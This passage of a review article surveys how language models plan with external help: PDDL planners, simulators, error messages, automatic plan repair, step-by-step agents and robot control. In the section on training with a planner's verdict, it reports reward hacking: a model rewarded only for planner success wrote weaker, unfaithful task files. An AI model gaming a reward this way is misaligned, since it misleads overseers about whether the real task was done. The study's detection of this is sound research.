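| Tyreworld (changing flat tyres) | 15 | 90 |

Most of the remaining failures came from the translation. In Floortile, GPT-4 left out facts about which tiles were next to each other, so the planner found no route between them. Without the example, LLM+P solved nothing in any domain. In one such attempt, GPT-4 added a made-up fact called "empty" and left out the fact that a block was on the table.

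LLM-Modulo and LLM+P both guarantee that any plan they return is valid according to the formal description, but the plan may still fail if that description is wrong. In the three-block task, suppose the file omits the fact that C is on A. A is still not marked as clear, and no action can clear it, so the planner reports that the task has no solution, which at least makes the error visible. Now suppose the file places C on the table and marks A as clear. The planner returns "pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, stack A on B", and a verifier using the same file accepts it. On the real table, the third step fails because A is underneath the other two blocks.

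GPT-5-mini made this kind of mistake when it gave the Sokoban corridors the wrong length. Still, the method can help newer models on tasks they describe correctly. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), GPT-5-mini solved 73% of Tower of Hanoi puzzles on its own and 91% when a system of agents wrote PDDL for a planner.

### A simulator that shows the state after every action

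In *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation*, Göbel, Lorang and colleagues (2026) built a simulator that lets the model search for a plan itself. At any point the model can look up the current state or the allowed actions, take one action, review its past actions or start again. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 102 Blocksworld tasks from planning competitions, with a limit of three minutes per task.

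| Method | Tasks solved | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, writing whole plans | 65 (63.7%) | 44,705 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, with the simulator | 68 (66.7%) | 254,796 |
| Fast Downward | 87 (85.3%) | – |

The simulator version solved three more tasks than the whole-plan version but used 5.7 times as many tokens per solution. The three extra tasks may be luck, because each method was run only once. The whole-plan version solved at least four tasks that the simulator version missed, so the simulator version solved at least seven that the whole-plan version missed, and a seven-to-four split could easily occur by chance.

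The whole-plan version also got more than one try at each task. A program checked each plan, and if the plan was invalid, the model started again from scratch until time ran out. It typically made 15 attempts on the tasks it failed. Both versions therefore had a verifier, and the test measured only what seeing each state added. The simulator version also had to make a separate request for every action, which is slow when a plan needs a hundred actions, and this version ran out of time on 28 tasks.

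Göbel and colleagues blame the content of the feedback. After each action, the simulator reports whether the action worked, the current state and whether the goal holds. A programmer's failed test, by contrast, points to a particular fault. The model has to judge its own progress from the simulator's reports, and it sometimes judged badly. It gave up on six tasks as unsolvable, four of which the whole-plan version solved. Progress is also hard to judge from a Blocksworld state, because a step that achieves part of the goal may have to be undone later. Göbel and colleagues suggest adding an estimate of the distance to the goal to each simulator reply, which would test their explanation.

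They also suspect that the model recalls Blocksworld solutions from its training data. On the 49 tasks that every method solved, its plans were mostly shorter than those of a Fast Downward setting that keeps improving its plan until time runs out. But a model can produce fairly short plans without recall by moving only the misplaced blocks and setting each one down at most once on the way to its final position. The model with the simulator also found a valid 186-action plan for a task that Fast Downward could not solve in time.

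### The 8-puzzle: legal moves without a direction

The 8-puzzle has eight numbered tiles and one gap on a 3×3 board. The player slides tiles into the gap until all eight are in order. No solvable position needs more than 31 moves, and a computer can easily search all 181,440 of them. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Schepanowski and Ling (2025) gave 50 of these puzzles to GPT-5-Thinking, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B, without letting them write code.

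GPT-5-Thinking did best, solving 30% in one attempt when the prompt demonstrated a simple search method. It then had three more attempts at each failed puzzle, each starting from the last legal position it had reached. It solved 68% in total when it received a message about its error and the length of the shortest remaining solution. The successes took an average of 24 minutes, 75,000 tokens and 49 moves, for puzzles that needed about 21 moves.

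More feedback did not always help. With a prompt that showed worked examples instead of a search method, GPT-5-Thinking did worse as the feedback became more detailed. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro both peaked at 18%, which they reached when they continued from their last legal position without any message.

In the final test, the prompt showed the board, the previous move and every legal move at each turn, so the model only had to choose one. None of the four models solved any puzzle within 50 moves. Every GPT-5-Thinking attempt ended because the model returned to an earlier position. GPT-5-mini usually reached the move limit, making about 47 legal moves on average but bringing the tiles only about six steps closer to their places.

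The list could not help much with choosing a direction, since two to four moves are always legal and most are not useful. But GPT-5-Thinking had solved 30% of the same puzzles without the list, so the new format must have removed something useful. The model now had to choose each move afresh, and its answer could contain only that move, so it could not record a plan for the next turn. The prompt also showed only one previous move, so the model could not see which positions it had already visited. The score of zero is therefore good evidence that listing the legal moves is not enough, but it probably understates how well these models can plan.

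### GAVEL: letting a program make the obvious repairs

Error messages helped much more with household plans. In *GAVEL* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a language model plans tasks such as fetching food, opening containers and running appliances. The system keeps a graph of the home that records where things are, what is open and what the robot is holding. It also stores the preconditions and effects of nine actions, so it can simulate a plan on the graph before the robot moves.

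When a step fails, the rules often imply the correction. If the robot tries to grasp a cup from across the room, the program inserts a step to walk to the cup. If the cup is in a closed cupboard, the program inserts steps to go to the cupboard and open it. The program also closes containers and switches off dangerous appliances that the plan leaves open or running. It sends the model a message only about faults it can't repair this way, and the model makes at most five attempts.

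Wang and colleagues tested the parts separately on 100 tasks averaging about 12 actions. They used two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Since the two models start from different scores, it helps to calculate what share of its failures each kind of help removed:

share removed = (after − before) / (100 − before)

| Help | Qwen3-4B: success (%) | Failures removed | Qwen3-8B: success (%) | Failures removed |
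|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.8 | – | 41.2 | – |
| Error messages | 55.4 | 43% | 76.4 | 60% |
| Automatic repair | 67.7 | 59% | 76.2 | 60% |
| Both | 88.8 | 86% | 91.8 | 86% |

The smaller model gained more from automatic repair than from error messages, probably because it is worse at acting on a message. Automatic repair needed only one plan from the model, while Qwen3-4B took an average of 3.4 attempts with error messages alone. The two methods work well together because they fix partly different faults.

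A second test shows what the language model contributes. A method that planned only from the differences between the current graph and the goal graph completed 60.2% of 500 longer instructions. The 199 it failed were exactly those that required an appliance to change something. For example, washing a plate means putting it in the dishwasher and switching the dishwasher on, but those steps can't be worked out by comparing a dirty plate with a clean one. GAVEL, which used Qwen3-8B to supply this kind of knowledge, completed 92.6% of the instructions.

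### Why some messages help more than others

By the same formula, the Blocksworld simulator removed about 8% of failures, compared with 43% and 60% for the error messages in GAVEL. The gap fits the idea that telling a model what is wrong helps more than showing it the current state. GAVEL's messages identify the step that cannot run, the unmet parts of the goal and any broken safety rule, so the model doesn't have to find them.

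But the three percentages come from very different tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 could already make repeated attempts before it was given the simulator, whereas the Qwen models started from a single plan. Much of GAVEL's gain may therefore come from extra attempts, as it did for LLM-Modulo. The Blocksworld plans were also much longer, often dozens of actions.

*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) avoids these problems with a controlled experiment on 50 short text adventures that each took two steps to win. The model wrote a plan of up to four commands and had four attempts. The experiment varied only the message the model received after a failed attempt. In one game, for instance, the model tried to open a chest that was already open. The table shows the percentage of games won.

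| Message after a failure | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| This command is not allowed | 28 | 16 |
| Its position in the plan and its wording | 36 | 18 |
| The same, plus up to 12 allowed commands, in a sentence | 70 | 58 |
| The same, plus up to 12 allowed commands, in labelled fields | 72 | 58 |

Compared with the bare error message, pointing to the faulty command raised the success rate only a little, while listing the alternatives more than doubled it. Extra attempts helped little without new information. On a subset of 15 games, models that received only the bare message won no more games with eight attempts than with four.

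In these results, an error message helps when it contains enough information to work out a correction. From "A is not clear", the model can infer that it should move whatever is on A. "Command 1 is not allowed" locates the fault exactly but doesn't give the model enough information to fix it.

They also seem to conflict with the 8-puzzle results, where a list of legal moves did not help at all. The difference is probably the distance to the goal. In a two-step adventure, the winning command may well be on the list, in the exact wording the game accepts, so the list comes close to giving the answer. Most 8-puzzles need around 20 correct choices in a row, and a list of legal moves doesn't show which move leads toward the goal. A list does help a model that doesn't know which actions are available, as was the case with GPT-3 in VirtualHome.

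### SocialGrid: good directions, poor driving

Even the best route helps an agent only if the agent follows it. *SocialGrid* (Shindo, Lin et al., 2026) places seven agents in a building with four rooms, each 10×10 cells, and gives them tasks to complete. An agent can step, turn and open doors, and it has to face an object before using it. In the assisted version, the A* search algorithm finds the best route, and the prompt suggests the best next action.

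GPT-OSS-120B did best without advice but completed only about half of its tasks, and it completed all of them with advice. The other models, with 14 to 80 billion parameters, also improved substantially, but none completed all of its tasks.

The agents still took many unnecessary steps. Shindo and colleagues scored each agent by dividing the length of the best route, including the actions needed for the task, by the number of steps the agent took. Even with advice, most models scored below 0.5 on the tasks they completed, and the score leaves out the tasks they failed. Typical faults in the game include walking back and forth, turning left and right on the spot, and opening and closing the same door. Other agents may cause some of the delay, because seven agents share the corridors and can block one another.

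A program that can compute the best action could also carry it out, leaving the model to decide which task to do next. GAVEL does something similar when it inserts missing steps itself, and GPT-4o did far better in large mazes once a program followed the corridors for it. In SocialGrid, by contrast, the model has to approve every step of the route, and it can depart from the route each time.

### Newer models

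Most of these tests used small or older models. GAVEL's final experiment included two models from 2026 and used 100 instructions, each combining two to five household tasks.

| Model | Alone (%) | With GAVEL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.4 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 23.6 | 89.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.6 | 99.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 38.6 | 99.4 |

The newer models needed the help almost as much as Qwen3-8B did, and benefited more from it. GAVEL removed about 99% of their failures and added almost nothing to their planning time, so they must rarely have needed a second attempt. Nearly all of their errors must have been the kind that a program can repair from the rules, such as a missing step to walk somewhere or open something. Missing steps were also the main problem in GPT-4o's household plans in 2024. Wang and colleagues did not test the newer models with error messages alone, so the experiment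 does not show whether these models could have made the repairs themselves.

The high scores also depend on the action rules being correct, because the program that repaired the plans and the program that marked them used the same rules. A full physics simulator gave the same results as the marking program on all 100 single tasks. But none of these tests checked whether a robot's arm could reach the object.

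Railway puzzles are a harder test of repair. In *Seeing Is Not Planning*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed models a picture of a board and asked them to add track so that every car would reach the engine in the right order. All the cars move at once, and the model has to submit the whole layout before they start. After a failure, it sees up to three pictures of what went wrong and can submit a new layout, with five attempts in all. The table covers the two strongest of the nine models tested.

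| Model and puzzles | First attempt (%) | Within five attempts (%) | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, 200 hard puzzles | 30.5 | 59.5 | 42% |
| GPT-6 Astra, 200 hard puzzles | 19.5 | 39.5 | 25% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, 1,000 mixed puzzles | 66.8 | 90.9 | 73% |
| GPT-6 Astra, 1,000 mixed puzzles | 59.6 | 83.5 | 59% |

None of the other seven models repaired more than 8% of its failures on the hard puzzles. GPT-6.1 Sol repaired 42% of its failures on those puzzles and 73% on the mixed set, with the same feedback. The share of failures removed therefore depends on the difficulty of the tasks and the quality of the help, which is another reason not to read much into the gap between 8% and 60%.

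Li and colleagues also tracked individual faults, using GPT-6.1 Terra, a weaker model. In its first revisions of 417 failed layouts, the model removed the fault shown in the pictures 175 times. Of those 175 revisions, 132 failed somewhere else and only 43 solved the puzzle. With a budget of 40,000 tokens, revising with the pictures worked no better than starting afresh without them.

The contrast with GAVEL probably comes from how the parts of a plan interact. Adding a step to open a cupboard rarely disrupts the rest of a household plan, but a piece of track can carry several cars, so a change that saves one may cause another to collide. As with the obstacle warnings that GPT-4 received on small grids, the feedback accurately identifies one fault, but avoiding that fault is only part of finding a plan that works.

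### Using a planner's verdict in training

All of this help arrives while the model is working on a task. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, used a planner's verdict to train the model instead. Their seven-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to write PDDL from English descriptions without seeing any examples written by people. It plays three roles:

- **Actor:** writes the domain file and the task file. Fast Downward then tries to solve the task and reports any errors.
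- **Judge:** predicts whether the planner will succeed.
- **Editor:** uses the planner's error report to correct the files, up to five times.

The Actor's reward is b₀ + 0.3s, where b₀ is 1 if the planner solves the first version and 0 if it does not, and s is the Judge's score between 0 and 1. The Editor's reward is b − 0.1T, where b is 1 if the planner succeeds after the last correction and 0 if it does not, and T is the number of corrections. This reward is highest when the repair succeeds in few corrections.

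The model writes the task that the planner solves, so if it is rewarded when the planner succeeds, it can earn the reward by making the task easier. If the goal is a tower of three blocks, a file that specifies only two of them will often be easier to solve. Zhang and colleagues therefore also checked whether each solved file matched the original task. The table gives average percentages over four domains, including Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld.

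| Method | Solved by the planner | Solved and faithful to the task |
|---|---|---|
| LLM+P with GPT-4o | 35.5 | 28.3 |
| The same Qwen model with error reports, no training | 49.8 | 37.5 |
| Training on the planner's success alone | 39.8 | 25.6 |
| Training with all three roles | 70.8 | 66.3 |

As the researchers had feared, when training used the planner's success alone, more than a third of the solved files described a different task, most often one with a weaker goal. With all three roles, that share fell to 6.4%.

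The fairest way to measure the effect of the training is to compare the trained model with the same Qwen model using error reports. The trained model had about 42% fewer failures. Its lead over LLM+P is larger but less informative. LLM+P solved none of the tasks about carrying objects with grippers here, but it solved all of them in the 2023 study, where it was given a worked example and a human-written domain file.

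The reason the Judge makes the files more faithful is less clear. It is trained on whether the planner succeeds, not on whether the files match the original task, so in principle it could learn to approve the same shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues argue that because the three roles share most of their parameters, the Actor has less freedom to develop its own shortcuts. But their results without the Judge are inconsistent. On Mystery Blocksworld, they report a success rate of 0% in one place and 13% faithful solutions in another.

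## Planning in advance compared with acting step by step

A model can write its whole plan before acting, or it can choose each action after seeing the result of the last one. In a study from October 2026, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found that planning in advance worked better, even though seeing each result should make the task easier. Their best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of the solvable tasks by planning in advance, while the best step-by-step agent solved 40%.

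### Fifty tasks with hidden rules

The study has 50 tasks, ten in each of five domains, and two of the ten in each domain have no solution. Blocksworld, Logistics and Gripper (a robot carrying balls between rooms) are old planning domains. The two new ones involve assigning web traffic to servers and patients to hospital beds. The shortest plans for the solvable tasks range from 2 to 63 actions. The models received an English description of each task but not the PDDL, which the verifier VAL used to check every action.

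The models were already old by the time of the study, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in versions from the summer of 2024, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite from early 2025. The researchers left out reasoning models because the prompting methods they wanted to test were designed for models that do not reason at length by themselves.

In one of the server tasks, servers S1 and S2 each handle one batch of traffic, and a third batch is waiting. The goal is to have all three batches on S1 and S2 switched off. This plan is valid:

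1. Take batch 2 off S2.
2. Assign batch 2 to S1.
3. Assign batch 3 to S1.
4. Switch off S2.

In the offline setting, the model returns a complete plan like this one or declares the task unsolvable. In the online setting, it uses separate tools to look up the goal, the list of actions or the current state, to carry out one action at a time, and to end the run by declaring that the goal holds or that the task is impossible. An illegal action, such as switching off S2 while it still has traffic, ends the run immediately, but a misspelt name only produces an error message. The agents' instructions included a warning about illegal actions and advice to look up the state when unsure.

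GPT-4o solved this task both ways. Online it made eight calls: three to inspect, four to act and one to finish.

Each model attempted every task once with each of six offline prompts and three online designs, which gives 1,200 offline and 600 online runs.

### Why acting should be no worse

An online agent can always fall back on planning in advance. It can read the task, work out a complete plan, carry out the steps and finish. If the plan is valid, the run succeeds. Suppose that c inspection calls reveal everything in the offline description and that the plan π has |π| actions. With one more call to finish, the agent needs

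c + |π| + 1 ≤ K

where K is the number of calls allowed. In this study c is 4, and for solvable tasks K is 20 or three times the length of the shortest plan, whichever is larger. The server task needs 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 calls out of 20, and the 63-action task needs 68 out of 189.

The argument also requires that actions have the same effects in the simulator as in the written rules, that nothing else changes the world, and that reasoning between calls does not count towards the limit. These conditions were met, and every successful offline plan would have fitted within the limit. The environment therefore cannot explain a lower online score.

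However, the argument is about an agent that someone could build, and none of the three designs in the study worked that way. In all three, the model produced one call at a time without first writing a complete plan. The online descriptions also used different wording from the offline ones, although they contained the same information.

### Results in the two settings

The table shows the percentage of the 40 solvable tasks that each model solved. The online column gives the results for ReAct, a common design in which the model writes a thought, makes one call, reads the result and repeats.

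| Model | Offline, plain prompt | Offline, best prompt | Online, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 77.5 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0 | 65.0 | 32.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0 | 25.0 | 12.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.5 | 27.5 | 7.5 |

Choosing the best of six prompts after seeing the results slightly inflates the offline scores. But every model also did worse online than with the plain offline prompt, so the offline advantage does not depend on that choice.

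Two additions to ReAct did not improve any model's score. In one, the model wrote itself a short lesson after each badly formed call. In the other, a second call to the same model reviewed each proposed action. This review barely reduced the number of illegal actions, and its rejections used up so many calls that 15% of runs on solvable tasks ran out, compared with 0.6% for plain ReAct.

The next table averages the offline prompts over the four models.

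| Prompt | What the model does before its final answer | Tokens per task | Solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Nothing | 1,500 | 35.0 |
| Step by step | Reasons freely | 4,300 | 47.5 |
| Plan-and-Solve | Lists 4–10 intermediate goals | 2,900 | 45.0 |
| Step-Back | Lists 6–12 constraints | 3,000 | 38.8 |
| Self-Refine | Checks a draft for wrong names and formatting, up to three times | 7,100 | 34.4 |
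| Tree of Thoughts | Proposes and scores alternative openings, keeping the best two | 32,300 | 27.5 |

The two methods that used the most tokens, about 5 and 22 times as many as the plain prompt, did no better than it on average. Tree of Thoughts resembles a search, but it uses the model's own scores to choose which openings to keep, and it never reconsiders an opening that the model scored badly.

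The methods that need less computation look more useful. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o solved nine more tasks but failed one it had solved before. With only 40 tasks and so many comparisons, a difference had to reach about 25 points to pass the study's statistical test. None did, but the gain from step-by-step reasoning may still be real.

### What ended the failed runs

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues sorted every failure by how it ended. These are percentages of all runs on solvable tasks:

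| Outcome | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Goal reached | 38.0 | 21.0 |
| Illegal action | 55.2 | 66.7 |
| Only legal actions, but no success | 5.5 | 12.3 |
| Unreadable answer | 1.3 | – |

Illegal actions were also the main cause of failure online, and they account for about two-thirds of the 17-point gap. The online agents took more illegal actions even though they could check the state before every action. Only 7.3% of actions followed a fresh check, and in 58% of the runs that contained any action, the agent never checked.

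The researchers think the gap is more likely to come from agents committing to an action before they have a complete plan, relying on beliefs they have not checked, than from agents not looking. The offline models never looked either, and they did better. Nothing in these tasks changes unless the agent changes it, so a planner that keeps careful track has no need to look.

The results by domain give this explanation some support. Online success was lowest relative to offline success in Blocksworld (7% against 30%), where the parts of a goal interfere with one another. The gap was smallest in Gripper (38% against 46%), where the robot repeats the same short routine and can choose the next step without planning far ahead. But a poor order of moves in Blocksworld should mostly waste steps, whereas illegal moves ended these runs, so the agents must also have lost track of which blocks were where.

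The rule that one error is fatal doesn't favour either setting in the scoring, because an illegal step also ruins an offline plan. But it does remove the main benefit of acting online, the chance to recover from an error.

GPT-4o's ReAct runs give a rough idea of how much that chance might help. The agent solved 16 of the 40 tasks, and 19 of its runs ended with an illegal action. It would have had to solve 7 of those 19 to match the plain offline prompt, and 15 to match the best one. If it recovered from about half of its errors, like the browser and desktop agents that Duan and colleagues examined, and then finished each of those runs without another serious mistake, it would overtake the plain prompt but not the best one. In Göbel and colleagues' Blocksworld simulator, where an illegal action merely failed, acting step by step did about as well as writing whole plans.

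So the rule probably explains much of why 40% is so low, but it is less likely to explain the whole gap from 78%. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suggest placing a verifier between the agent and the world to block illegal actions before they happen, so that the agent could correct each error, but they did not test whether this works.

### Tasks with no solution

The researchers made the ten unsolvable tasks by altering solvable ones. In one, they removed the destination city's only truck. In another, the goal is a circular tower, in which following the blocks downwards leads back to the starting block.

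The models recognised that a task was unsolvable in 32 of the 360 runs on unsolvable tasks (8.9%). More than half of the offline successes came from a single Gripper task, in which the robot can never pick up a ball. No offline run recognised an unsolvable Blocksworld task, whereas o1-preview had recognised 27% of a different set in 2024. Only one of the 1,440 runs on solvable tasks ended with a claim that the task was unsolvable.

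Both prompts explained how to declare a task unsolvable. The offline prompt also advised the model to make the safest progress if it was unsure, which may have encouraged it to write a plan. Online, the agents had 40 calls in which to discover that they were stuck, but about nine in ten of the missed cases ended in an illegal action.

Newer models still have this weakness. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) tested agents on tasks that required a capability they lacked, and found that they often continued anyway. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was better at stopping, while open Qwen models were especially likely to continue. A missing tool should be easier to notice than a contradiction hidden in a goal, since the agent can compare the task with its list of tools.

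### Household agents that were given a plan

The best offline plans worked because a program checked them exactly as written. But an agent with a plan in its prompt may not follow it. Oota, Herrera and colleagues measured how often agents depart from their plans in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026). One of their tests used ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator with tasks such as cleaning a mug and putting it in the coffee machine.

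The model first chose a type of plan and wrote it out. An ordinary ReAct agent then received the plan in its prompt. A program counted the plan as followed if the agent took every step in the stated order, even with other actions in between. On ALFWorld, the three models followed their plans in 22–27% of runs. They did so in 37–50% of runs with plans of four or five steps, and in 5–21% of runs with plans of six or seven.

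These figures are approximate, since two people who judged 100 of the runs by hand agreed on only 71. Departing from a plan can also be sensible. If the plan is to search the countertop and then the cupboard, and the mug is on the countertop, there is no reason to open the cupboard.

Oota and colleagues then built four programs that controlled the order of the work and called the model for each part. The table gives the percentage of the 134 ALFWorld tasks completed by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Chinese model from 2026.

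| Method | Completed (%) |
|---|---|
| ReAct, no plan | 44 |
| ReAct, with the plan in its prompt | 48 |
| Fixed plan: the program hands over one step at a time | 56 |
| Sequential: the same, with replanning between steps | 63 |
| Hierarchical: the program splits the task into subgoals and then single actions | 84 |
| Search: the model tries several plans and a judge picks the best run | 92 |
| The model chooses one of the last four methods for each task | 72 |

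Enforcing the plan accounts for only part of the rise from 48% to 92%. The fixed plan, which is the strictest version because nothing can change its steps, added eight points. Even there, the model's instructions described each step as a hint it could ignore if the situation called for something else, so the programs controlled only the order in which the model received the steps.

Search also had several chances. It tried about three plans per task, each in a freshly reset home, and a model acting as judge chose the most promising run without knowing which had succeeded. To test whether the extra chances explained the result, the researchers gave plain ReAct three runs and the same judge. It completed 53%. Counting a task as complete if any of the three runs succeeded raised that to 60%. Extra attempts alone therefore cannot account for most of the lead over ReAct, and trying plans that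 differ from one another probably helped. (Fresh starts are easy in a simulator and rare in a real kitchen.)

The advantage varied between models. Search raised Qwen3.6-35B from 54% to 80%, but Google's Gemma-4-26B did better with the hierarchical method. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, the best method raised DeepSeek's score from 36% to 44%. The models were also poor at choosing a method, and shuffling their choices among the tasks would have worked about as well.

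The quality of a written plan was a poor predictor of success. A judge model that saw only the written plans gave DeepSeek's ReAct plans 2.84 out of 3 and its Search plans 2.53, although Search completed nearly twice as many tasks. Within each method, the correlation between a plan's score and its success never exceeded 0.18.

### Why the two studies give such different scores

The ALFWorld agents worked under much easier conditions:

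| | PDDL tasks | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal actions | End the run | The simulator lists the allowed actions and matches the agent's text to the closest one |
| Fresh starts | None | About three per task with Search |
| Looking at the state | Optional | Part of the instructions for each step |
| Information at the start | Complete | The agent has to find the objects |
| Models | 2024 and early 2025, without long reasoning | 2026, with reasoning |

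The first row probably matters a great deal, because illegal actions ended two-thirds of the online PDDL runs, and an ALFWorld agent can hardly take one. But forgiving rules and newer models are not enough. DeepSeek completed only 48% of the ALFWorld tasks when its prompt included a plan.

The studies agree more than their headline figures suggest, since in both, a model that chose actions one at a time did worse than the same model in a more organised procedure. The ALFWorld results also show a practical problem with the argument that an online agent can always plan first. In that argument, the agent carries out its plan mechanically, but adding a plan to DeepSeek's prompt raised its score by only four points, so a program would have to carry out the plan.

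### When the map is incomplete

Planning everything in advance is less attractive when the planner lacks information. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, using a game in which the model knows which of nine rooms contains a coin but not how the rooms connect. One version of the agent guessed the missing connections and planned the whole route. The other planned only as far as the known connections allowed. After a wrong move, the agent received an error message and could replan from its current position.

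The two versions solved similar shares of the games. The guessing version made far more failed moves, and without hints about the layout it saved few calls to the model. When the prompt included reliable hints, such as one room lying west of another 83% of the time, it needed about 40% fewer calls than the cautious version. It also tended to treat likely connections as certain, which would be a problem if the hints were wrong. If one failed move ended the game, as in the PDDL study, the guessing version would have lost many of the games it solved.

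Huang and colleagues recommend long plans where information is reliable and mistakes have minor consequences, and short ones where the consequences are serious, as in a laboratory procedure. In the PDDL study, complete plans did better even though the consequences of a mistake were as serious as possible. This appears to contradict the recommendation, but the tasks supplied every relevant fact at the start, so the agents had nothing to learn by acting.

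An agent can revise a long plan even when it has complete information. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents, describes a comparison on well-defined data tasks. Agents that wrote a full plan and revised it only when something went wrong were as accurate as agents that reasoned afresh before every step, and they used a third to a half as many tokens.

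## Language models in charge of robots in 2026

In a written planning task, an action either works or it doesn't, and the rules state exactly what it changes. A robot's hand can close on a mug and lose it halfway to the shelf. SayCan, in 2022, left that problem to skills that its engineers had trained beforehand, and the language model only chose among them. By late 2026, language models could direct the motions themselves. They held the top two places in a ranking of robot-control programs described in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), ahead of every system built specially for robots. (Playground offers evaluations of robot models.)

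OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has been tested the most broadly. Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, tested it on twelve simulated benchmarks and eight real robots. It solved nearly every task on several of the benchmarks, but it failed every attempt to insert a plug with the real robots.

### Twelve benchmarks and a folder of notes

Five of the benchmarks use robot arms at a table, two use robot hands with fingers, and one uses a humanoid. Another, BEHAVIOR, consists of complete household chores. In the remaining three, the model follows directions through a building.

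Most benchmarks come with demonstrations, which are recordings of a robot doing the task successfully. Researchers normally use them to train a control program. Cai and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra's weights unchanged and let it study the recordings instead:

1. For each task, the model examines the demonstrations and writes a folder of notes and code. The folder typically contains written guidance, example motions and pictures, short programs for calculating movements, and advice on checking whether a step has worked and what to do if it hasn't.
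2. The researchers freeze the folder.
3. Each test begins in a fresh session with that folder. The model looks at the camera images, chooses a short motion, looks at the result and chooses again.
4. If the task is unfinished at the benchmark's usual step limit, the same attempt continues from where it stopped, up to ten times the limit.

A step here is a small command to the motors. RoboDojo, a set of 42 tasks for a two-armed robot, runs at 25 steps per second.

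The notes help most when the demonstrations closely match the test. On four humanoid tasks, the notes raised the success rate from 71% to 91%. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on seven of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Typical task | Best earlier result | GPT-6 Astra, usual limit | GPT-6 Astra, up to ten times the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long++ | Put the soup, then the cream cheese, in a basket | 82.0 | 97.5 | 100 |
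| LIBERO-Ultra-Long | Organise a kitchen in a fixed order | 44.0 | 82.2 | 98.9 |
| DexJoCo | Assemble parts with a robot hand | 40.3 | 78.2 | 87.3 |
| RoboDojo | Hang mugs, insert a key, fold clothes | 31.4 | 27.6 | 81.9 |
| Bench2Dex | Complete a jigsaw with two hands | 25.5 | 25.6 | 61.5 |
| BEHAVIOR | Carry out a whole household chore | 14.8 | 37.0 | – |
| LHPR-VLN | Visit several places in a building in turn | 5.3 | 25.4 | 28.9 |

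The earlier systems worked within the usual step limit, so the first GPT-6 Astra column is the fair comparison. On RoboDojo, GPT-6 Astra was slightly behind the best earlier system until Cai and colleagues allowed it more steps. They did not extend BEHAVIOR's usual limit, which is already long.

### What extra steps can repair

Extra steps help because GPT-6 Astra often detects that an action has failed and tries a different one. In a DexJoCo task that involved folding a pair of glasses, it switched to gripping them from the side, tested the grip with a small lift and finished after the usual step limit.

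A simple calculation gives a sense of how many failures allow a second try. Suppose that each further stretch of the usual length offers the same chance of finishing, p, as the first stretch did. After ten stretches, the success rate would be

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

For RoboDojo, p is 0.276 and the formula gives 96%, but the model reached 82%. The formula gives 95% for both Bench2Dex and LHPR-VLN, where the results were 62% and 29% respectively. The formula is only a rough yardstick, because some tasks take longer than the usual limit. The 82% on RoboDojo means that most failed attempts there could still be repaired. In LHPR-VLN, an agent that could not find an intermediate destination might lose track of its plan and wander, and ten times as many steps mostly led to more wandering.

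Individual RoboDojo tasks show the same contrast. With extra steps, the number of successes in five attempts rose from zero to four for both hanging mugs and sweeping blocks, but stayed at three for pouring liquid into a cup. In one failed pouring attempt, the cup tipped over early. GPT-6 Astra stood it up and resumed pouring, but could not recover the spilled liquid.

All this retrying takes a long time, which the simulator doesn't count because it pauses while the model runs. RoboDojo's usual limits allow 8 to 76 seconds of motion, and the model took an average of 55 minutes to compute that motion. In the group of twelve tasks that includes the mugs, an extended attempt took an average of five and a half hours and used 52 million tokens, which would cost about $52 at Cai and colleagues' rule of thumb of a dollar per million tokens. Even the nearly solved LIBERO-Long++ tasks took almost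 an hour and cost about a dollar each.

### How far ahead to commit

In tasks with exact rules, older models had done better by writing a complete plan than by choosing one action at a time. But on RoboDojo, Cai and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra, working without notes, solved 15.6% of tasks when it chose one motion at a time and 11.4% when it had to commit to four. When it could choose how many to commit to, from one to four, it solved 20.0% and used less than half as many tokens as with single motions.

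In Blocksworld, it is enough to keep careful track of the blocks, but a robot's grip can slip. Checking the scene after each motion therefore helps a lot, though less when the hand is only moving through empty space. This is probably why varying the number of motions between checks worked best.

A second comparison added a smaller program, trained on RoboDojo's demonstrations, that turns camera images directly into motions.

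| Who controls the robot | Solved (%) | Tokens per attempt (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| The trained program alone | 6.9 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra sets subgoals and the program carries them out unchecked | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 15.6 | 2.6 |
| The program proposes motions and GPT-6 Astra checks them, four at a time | 25.8 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra with its notes | 29.7 | 9.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra with its notes, checking the program's proposals | 54.2 | 19.3 |

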